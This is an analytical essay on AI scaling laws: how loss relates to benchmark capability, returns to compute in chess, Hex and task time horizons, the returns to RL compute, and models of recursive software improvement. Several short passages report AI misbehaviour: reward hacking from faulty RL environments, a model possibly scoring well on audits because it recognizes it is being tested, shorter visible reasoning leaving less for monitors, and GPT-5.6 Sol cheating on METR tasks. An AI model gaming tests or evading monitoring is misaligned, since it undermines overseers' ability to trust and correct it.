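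Longer reasoning would not lower a model's published loss, because a loss test gives the model no room to reason first. Most benchmarks let a model write as much as it likes and score only the final answer. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, the working a model writes out before answering, does not lower its perplexity.

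The sets of equal-loss models fit this account well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, and o1 and o3 were OpenAI's early reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical losses, which suggests that they started from nearly the same pretrained model.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Those pairs show that capability can rise while loss stays the same, but they were chosen because they show this. Vladimir Ivanov's estimate is more systematic. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. The pretrained version of each was also available, so Ivanov could measure its loss directly. He used text that appeared after every model's training data ended, which rules out memorization, and corrected for differences between tokenizers.

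He then fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

index score = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The number c is the gain per year for models with the same loss. Its estimated value is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On this estimate, open-weight models would still improve about half as fast if developers could no longer lower the loss.

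The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and measuring loss on a different kind of text hardly changes the result. But the release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer answers, and any training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. Training aimed at the benchmarks would raise scores without adding much general ability. Ivanov found that larger changes to the method, such as looking at one developer's models alone, moved the estimate more, although 52% stayed within the error bars each time.

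Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and the earlier pairs suggest that it can be too low. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's score rose by about 12 points in eight months with no change in loss. Epoch AI found that the best models of any kind were improving more slowly, at 14 points a year. Much of Sonnet's gain was probably a one-time step from introducing reasoning, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because all of his models already had it. If loss reached a limit, developers would have no way to improve pretraining and would move researchers and chips to the later stages. Models might then improve at fixed loss faster than they did between 2025 and 2026.

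### Lower loss across generations

Loss predicts capability much better when the later stages of training are similar. None of the following OpenAI models had reasoning training, and the scores are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 113 to 118, depending on the version |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.6 |

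Among these models, lower loss always goes with a higher score. GPT-4.5 ranks where its loss would predict among models of its own kind, although comparing it with o3 had made loss look like a poor predictor of capability.

Anthropic's models of 2026, all of them reasoning models, show the same pattern on the company's index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
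| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly below it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues more broadly that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

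Most of the models with lower losses are also newer and benefited from better reinforcement learning, so the table can't separate the two effects. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with practically the same loss, so the later stages of training contributed something.

The gain in score for a given reduction in loss also varies. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the loss fell by 0.016 and Epoch AI's score rose by 3.5 points, or about 2 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. From Fable 5 to the November internal model, Anthropic's index rose by more than 6 points for each 0.01. Perhaps reductions in loss become more valuable as the loss gets lower, as Pachocki expects, or perhaps the later stages improved more in 2026. Either way, someone who had used the 2024 rate to predict the capability of the 2026 models would have badly underestimated it.

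The index also becomes less certain at these high scores. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 a score of 162.5, more than seven points below Anthropic's figure, whereas the two organizations nearly agreed on the models of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration and includes internal benchmarks. A single score can also hide large differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but lost by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

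### The missing break in the capability trend

If lower loss brings more capability, a sudden change in how fast loss falls should show up in capability scores. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index began rising faster at that point.

OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 11 points between o1, in December 2024, and GPT-5.2, a year later, while the loss hardly changed. Over the next seven months, as the loss started to drop steeply, the score rose by about 8 points to GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a yearly pace of 13 or 14 points, a little faster than before, but measurement error could easily account for the difference.

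Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered in a note on December 5. They suggest that a model's benchmark score depends on both how well it predicts text and how effectively it uses additional output tokens. Both capability indices let models write as much as they need, so a model that makes better use of a long answer scores higher even if its loss is the same. The balance between prediction and token use has shifted over time at OpenAI.

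A hypothetical example shows how this could hide the break. Suppose a company's models gained 2 points a year from lower loss and 12 from better use of tokens. Later, the gain from loss rises to 10 points a year, while the gain from tokens falls to 4. The index rises by 14 points a year in both periods, even though the loss curve has bent sharply.

The second factor clearly exists, since it separates o3 from GPT-4o. The timing is the weaker part of the explanation, because the break disappears only if gains from token use slow down just as gains from loss speed up, and by about the right amount. METR presents its notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports, and the researchers call this one a possible explanation. Scoring the same models with a small, fixed allowance of output tokens would test it. If the explanation is right, the break should reappear.

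The index's history is at least consistent with it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% increase in the index's growth rate to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026, adds that only OpenAI accelerated then. Anthropic's growth rate rose by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this was because large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there. OpenAI's index thus accelerated while its models' loss was nearly flat.

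The flat stretch may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could within a few months apply the research and unused computing power it had accumulated. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the meantime, and its decline also seems to have sped up in 2026, though METR finds this change less clear than OpenAI's. An apparent leap in pretraining can therefore be partly a developer catching up.

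### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss

Kaplan led the 2020 study that made loss the standard measure of returns to scale, so his doubts about it in 2026 deserve attention. He still values loss as a forecasting tool and an early warning, but he has three objections to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit.

Reinforcement learning is one problem for limits based on loss. If companies had agreed not to train any model with a loss below 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

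机器之心 recounts an argument that developers could also raise their loss figures with almost no downside. A company that lowered the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining could report a worse loss and still have an equally good model after reinforcement learning. It could also train partly on an objective other than predicting the next token. No customer pays for a low loss, so a worse figure does no commercial harm. To get a worse capability score, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. This is a practical version of the model that never writes the letter Z, and it seems to me the strongest of the three objections because it would apply even if reinforcement learning added nothing.

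Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit would push companies toward small pretrained models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. A flaw in one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing what people wanted, and Anthropic links some recent incidents to faulty environments. In automated audits of four models that went through the same later training, the larger models also behaved better, with misalignment scores (lower is better) of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

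The evidence comes from only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, and a model that recognizes an audit could score well without being better aligned. Stronger pretraining also has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too.

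He proposes tracking loss alongside a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Kaplan argues that because algorithms have improved so quickly, a model's training compute is a far poorer guide to its capability than its loss is. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available. California and New York use that figure to decide which models fall under their safety laws. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

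## Returns to compute measured in playing strength and task length

A ten-point gain on a capability index has no fixed meaning outside the index. Games give a clearer measure, because two programs can play each other and the score shows how much stronger one is. Chess programmers measured returns to hardware this way decades before anyone fitted a scaling law to a language model.

### Chess and the Elo scale

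On the Elo scale, if one player's rating is d points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%.

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built the chess machine Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. Thompson then played copies of Belle against each other in twenty-game matches, with one copy searching one level deeper than the other (a level is one move by one side). The copy that searched three levels scored 4 points out of 20 against the copy that searched four, which scored 5.5 against a copy that searched five. By the Elo formula, these scores imply gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points, though twenty games leave a wide margin of error. Thompson settled on roughly 250 rating points per level. Each extra level multiplied the number of positions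 to search by about 5.5, so the gain was about 100 rating points per doubling of speed, the figure he still gave in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005).

A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings. If each doubling added 100 rating points, the faster copy would have an expected score of 99.7% against the slower one. The true figure is probably lower, because Thompson found in a longer series of matches that the gains shrank once ratings passed about 2,000.

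The fizzle argument assumes a constant gain per doubling of compute, but the Elo scale is itself logarithmic. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the same results look different in terms of playing strength, γ. A player of strength γ₁ beats one of strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), as if each held that many tickets in a lottery. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, plus a constant. At 100 Elo points per doubling, strength grows as compute to the power 0.83, so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies strength by about 300.

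The chance of beating a particular opponent can't exceed 100%, so added compute eventually stops raising it. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat the champion gains nothing from a larger computer.

### A learning program on boards of different sizes

Belle followed rules that people had written. Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, ran a similar experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. He chose Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The rules are simple, and enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

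For "Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games" (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 networks of different depths and widths to play Hex. He trained them for different lengths of time and saved 2,800 snapshots. The snapshots played each other, with 1,024 games per pairing. He also matched the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and anchored the ratings by setting MoHex's to zero. The training took about 500 GPU-hours in total, spread over many rented machines.

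For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any network reached at each amount of compute, so that badly chosen network sizes would not distort the curve. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, the rating rises by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, whatever the board size. Adding one row and one column to the board raises the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved rapidly as Jones added more small boards.

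A thousandfold increase in compute adds up to 1,500 points of playing strength, though it adds nothing once a network plays perfectly. On the 9 × 9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 points apart, so an increase of 1,500 points covers most of that range.

In the range where more compute still improves play, a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple contest gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex player's compute gives it a proportional number of strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The fitted slope implies a win rate of about 70%, with strength growing as compute to the power 1.25, slightly faster than in the contest.

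At Jared Kaplan's suggestion, Jones also varied how far the program searched during a match. A program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much compute in play to reach the same strength. For example, a program that examined 10 positions per move could match one that examined 150 but had a tenth of the training compute. Jones was surprised that compute in training and compute in play could replace each other so easily, because he had thought of compute in play as much cheaper. He later reasoned that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position.

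This experiment comes closer to the 2013 question than the language-model laws do, because the program learns, the algorithm stays fixed while compute varies, and the result is measured in games won. It also measures training and running a model in the same unit. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same logarithmic growth in Connect Four and Pentago, so the pattern is not unique to Hex.

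Games leave out most of what makes it hard to measure how much capability added compute produces. AlphaZero generates its own training data, so it never runs short, and every game has a clear winner. The best strategy is known for small Hex boards, but nobody knows what perfect performance in research would be. Elo ratings also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Jones checked for this by rating every snapshot against one strong player, and found the same pattern with more noise. He found no sudden jump in skill as compute grew, but said this might be specific to a game with such simple rules.

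### Turning loss into a length of text

Most useful work has no opponent to beat. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a unit for language models that does not need one, the number of tokens an expert judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI calls the method the Direct Approach.

Suppose the irreducible loss, E, is the real uncertainty in human text. The reducible loss, L − E, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities. The judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching a chosen confidence c. At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence. The judge sometimes becomes confident of the wrong answer, which lowers the average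 to 1.76. Human judges use evidence less efficiently, so the authors multiply by a slowdown factor s. In simplified form, the number of tokens is

k = s · (2c − 1) · ln(c / (1 − c)) / (L − E)

DeepMind's published formula gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of about 0.25. At that loss, an ideal judge would need 7 tokens to tell Chinchilla's writing from human writing, and a judge fifty times slower would need about 360.

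Because k is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by only 2.9. Reaching 10,000 tokens, the length of a scientific paper, with the same slow judge would take around 10³³ FLOP. The corrected constants from 2024 lower this to about 6 × 10³⁰, roughly 200 times less, although the error in the original curve fit barely changed the predictions for existing models.

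The inputs are also very uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch staff, who put the slowdown factor between about 10 and 290, and the length a transformative model would need between about 3,000 and 140,000 tokens. They describe an experiment that could measure the slowdown by having volunteers try to identify a model's writing, but they had no results.

The method assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence", so a model whose chess moves cannot be told apart from a grandmaster's over 250 moves must play well. But a program can play Go superbly without playing like a person, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat their estimate as an upper bound on the compute needed.

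The assumption is weaker for long intellectual work than for chess. A model that has learned to imitate the average scientific paper passes as an average author, but the text doesn't show whether the experiments would work. As in the earlier proof example, a model could write 995 routine tokens perfectly and get the five decisive ones wrong. A human judge might miss errors that an ideal judge would notice. Also, the loss measures how badly the model predicts human text, while the judge reads the model's own text, where one early mistake can lead to others.

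A reader of the forum version of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected to its use of E, the fitted floor on loss. E is only the loss that one model design would approach on one collection of text, so it need not be the entropy of language or have anything to do with human ability. This objection is correct and undermines the claim to an upper bound. If the true floor is lower than the fitted one, a model that seems almost perfect still differs from people in ways the formula does not count. Epoch AI later built a forecasting model on the method and warned that its output did not represent the authors' overall views.

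In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss as an intermediate step. They found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law. Successive halvings of the logarithm raise a score of 25% to 50%, then 71%, then 84%. The curve can be used to forecast scores on a particular test, but not what a person could do with the model.

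### Time horizons

METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Its suite has 228 software tasks, and for each one METR has either timed skilled professionals or estimated how long they would need. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its probability of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model that solves 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 15% of four-hour tasks has a time horizon of one hour. The hour is the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

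GPT-4 has a time horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of how time horizons are estimated. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

These figures describe progress over time, and compute is only one of the things that changed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots OpenAI's total research compute beside the time horizons of its models, and both grew exponentially at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. The chart alone doesn't establish that a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by a thousand, because OpenAI's algorithms improved during the same years, and anything else that grew exponentially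 would fit the chart equally well.

To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its family's models, which come in several sizes, with much the same methods. On logarithmic axes, a plot of horizon against training compute is nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope is about 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by about 23, which turns one hour into about three working days.

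This is probably the most direct answer to the 2013 question for a general-purpose system, but the evidence is thin. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and METR measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual. The line also bends downward at the top, partly because Meta trained every Llama size on the same text, which wastes compute on the large models. Correcting for this improved Whitfill and colleagues' fit but left some of the bend, so 23 could be too high for a thousandfold increase beyond the range they studied.

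The slope also allows a rough division of the historical trend between algorithms and compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms had the same effect as a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The resulting split attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to algorithms and the rest to training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this split to the faster trend since 2023, in which the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. Compute alone would then give about 2.8-fold growth a year.

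Fogelson and colleagues describe one reason why horizons might follow a power law. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each with probability ε, the 50% horizon is about 0.69/ε steps. A model with a 1% error rate therefore has a horizon of about 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues similarly that expensive training runs are worthwhile because a small gain on each step produces a large gain on a long task.

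However, the mechanism does not match the measured slope. If step errors fell as fast as reducible loss, doubling the horizon would take about 90 times the compute. The Llama and Qwen models needed less than five times the compute. Models may catch and repair many of their mistakes, so one failed step doesn't ruin the task, or the errors that matter may fall much faster than the average loss. In either case, loss would greatly understate the returns to compute on long tasks.

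Time horizons are also becoming hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even its expanded suite nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. It also describes METR's attempt to test GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when the model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11 hours counting those runs as failures, 71 hours excluding them and more than 270 hours counting them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

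### Compute spent on reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the recent pace of progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Whether progress slows depends on how much each extra unit of reinforcement learning compute improves performance.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They trained mostly a Meta model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and checked it on 1,000 problems they had held back. A power law fitted poorly, so they used an S-shaped curve:

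R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share before training, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The example below uses a ceiling of 60% and B = 2, which are close to the values for their best method, and an invented starting rate of 20%.

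| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to M | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 20.4% |
| 1/3 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 59.6% |
| 100 | 60.0% |

Nearly all the gain comes within a hundredfold range of compute, so a thousandfold increase could add 40 points or almost none, depending on where it starts. The ceiling can change even when the task stays the same. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, passed the small model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so returns at this stage also depend on how much compute a developer has used for pretraining.

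Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted its performance at 100,000. The forecast is useful, but it extrapolates only twofold, compared with ten-thousandfold in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that predictions in mathematics are reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, with more variation in coding and planning. It notes that the plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most researchers can afford, so several groups fit a plain logarithm instead. The two formulas agree in the middle of the curve but diverge later, in the range that matters to a developer planning a much larger run.

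### Longer reasoning and Ord's exchange rates

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the returns to reinforcement learning compute with the returns to letting a model reason for longer. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. A hundredfold increase in reasoning tokens raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% across four orders of magnitude of compute.

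One possible reason is that a model's answers get longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic chart.

The poor returns to reinforcement learning hardly mattered while it used a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were close. Longer reasoning, by contrast, costs the developer more every time someone uses the model.

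Ord also estimated how much reinforcement learning compute would match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, about the step from one GPT generation to the next. His answer was a millionfold increase, which would be unaffordable. Citing Jones, he assumes that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth a thousandfold increase in reasoning, and he then doubles the orders of magnitude to get the figure for reinforcement learning. But in Jones's results, a tenfold increase in training is worth a fifteenfold increase in reasoning, so a hundredfold increase is worth 15 × 15, or 225. Doubling the orders of magnitude then gives about 50,000. This would still be impractical for a developer already spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, but the twentyfold difference shows how rough the estimate is.

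Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that most gains from reinforcement learning come with longer answers but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts that mostly had no numbers on their horizontal axes, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, their best method improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of extra reasoning, which a comparison on a single exam cannot show.

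Epoch AI also argues that the cost of reasoning falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it suspects that benchmarks overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones. This weakens Ord's worry about the cost of using models, but it doesn't show that extra compute produces more capability at the frontier. Fogelson and colleagues note that the returns to longer reasoning have diminished sharply on METR's time horizons, which have no built-in maximum.

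## From returns on hardware to returns on cognitive reinvestment

A developer who buys more chips can use a scaling law to estimate the result in loss, playing strength or task length. Yudkowsky's factor k describes a loop in which an AI's work improves the AI, which then does more work. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the key claim the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

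A scaling exponent covers only part of that loop. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whoever pays for the compute. Two companies could train identical models on identical chips, and so have the same exponent, but differ in who does the research. If people do all of it at the first company, while at the second the models do most of it and each better model speeds up work on the next, the second could have a large k and the first almost none. The exponent therefore doesn't measure k, and a shallow scaling curve doesn't by itself imply a fizzle.

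Revenue can also create a feedback loop, because customers pay for a better model and the company spends the money on chips for the next one. But this reinvestment has to wait for factories to build the chips. Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion needs a faster route, and better algorithms are the obvious one because they run on hardware the company already owns. Comparing better algorithms with more chips requires a common unit.

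### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. To measure that gain, researchers train a model with the new method, note its loss, and use the old method's scaling law to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. The efficiency gain is that estimate divided by the compute the new method used.

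Suppose a new method lowers the reducible loss by 10% without any extra compute. With the corrected DeepMind exponent of 0.178, the old method would have needed (1/0.9)^(1/0.178), or about 1.8 times as much compute, to match that. If the developer also doubles the number of chips, effective compute rises 3.6-fold. With the exponent of about 0.1 that Porian and colleagues found in smaller runs, the same 10% reduction is equivalent to 2.9 times as much compute. A given algorithmic improvement therefore replaces more hardware when the returns to hardware are lower.

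The method fails when researchers change the training text, because a model trained on more code will predict code better whether or not it is generally more able. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, therefore compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They combined each year's published training methods with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better text gave the same gain as 12 times the compute, and better methods the same gain as 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

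Others have found faster progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes estimates from several fields. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

| Field | Time for training efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Translation | 4 or 6 months, in two analyses |
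| Go | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | 25 days |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |

The figures for translation and games come from rougher analyses of shorter periods. Outside AI, nearly half of algorithm families hardly improved over several decades, so steady doubling is not a general rule.

For language models, Forethought also cites an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability has halved every 3.6 months since late 2021. That figure includes cheaper chips and lower profit margins, while the 8-month figure leaves out gains from later stages of training. Forethought assumes a value between the two, with efficiency doubling about every six months in both training and running. This is a fourfold gain each year, close to the 3.5-fold gain that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from time horizons.

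### A model of the software loop

Forethought's researchers, among them Tom Davidson, ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. They expect that soon after this point a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That would speed up progress at once. Whether progress then kept accelerating depends on a number they call r:

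r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

In other words, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. The threshold is 1, for the following reason:

1. Software efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers.
2. The next doubling is harder. It takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one.
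3. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

If r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
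| Second doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Fifth doubling | 12.0 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten, about a thousandfold gain | 12.3 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

With r at 1.25, the formula allows infinitely many doublings within four years. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall, but the model doesn't show when. With r at 0.8, software never stops improving, so the slowdown is milder than in the 2013 fizzle, where the gains almost vanish after one round.

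Forethought concludes that r is probably above 1, because software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers producing it. The weak point is measuring input by researchers alone. Companies also acquired many more chips for experiments while they were hiring, and some of the progress presumably came from those chips. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months and the number of researchers every nine, which gives r = 1.5. If researchers and experimental chips together amount to an input that doubles every five months, r is 0.83. The nine and the five are invented, but they show that the same history of efficiency can lead to opposite forecasts, depending on how input is measured.

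### What scaling laws supply and what they leave open

Scaling laws supply the numerator of r because they express an algorithmic improvement as an equivalent amount of compute. They also help estimate what a company gets by using an efficiency gain to build a stronger model instead of a cheaper one. Whitfill and colleagues' slope implies that doubling effective compute lengthens a model's time horizon by about 37%.

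They also expose a problem with the first step of the argument. Under DeepMind's rule, the best model size grows roughly as the square root of training compute. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach some loss, and nothing else changes, the resulting model has about 70% as many parameters. The same chips can then run about 1.4 times as many copies, instead of twice as many. If that were the only effect, the threshold for r would be 2. Forethought's case therefore depends on the separate evidence that running costs have fallen quickly.

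Scaling laws do not cover the rest of the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three links. A higher capability score gives a company more research labor, more labor gives it more total research effort, and more effort produces a higher score. Suppose 1% better software brings a% more research labor, 1% more labor brings b% more research effort with the chips held fixed, and 1% more effort brings r% better software. Progress accelerates when a × b × r is greater than 1. If b is 0.5 because researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish, r would have to exceed 2 even with a = 1.

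METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic offers some evidence on each link. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, though Anthropic redacted much of the supporting detail. Davidson updated his views as follows:

- He now considers the link from capability to labor much stronger than he had thought. The amount of research labor, adjusted for quality, rose much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index.
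- Progress sped up although the growth of training compute did not, so he rejects the extreme view that extra labor hardly helps without faster-growing compute. A milder limit, where compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, remains plausible to him.
- The link from effort back to capability seems a bit stronger, because part of the speed-up apparently had causes other than AI. Progress had become easier to make.

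Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way". That seems right, partly because a speed-up alone doesn't show whether progress will compound. A company that suddenly gains a large automated workforce moves faster at first whether r is 0.8 or 1.25, and the difference appears only in later rounds.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

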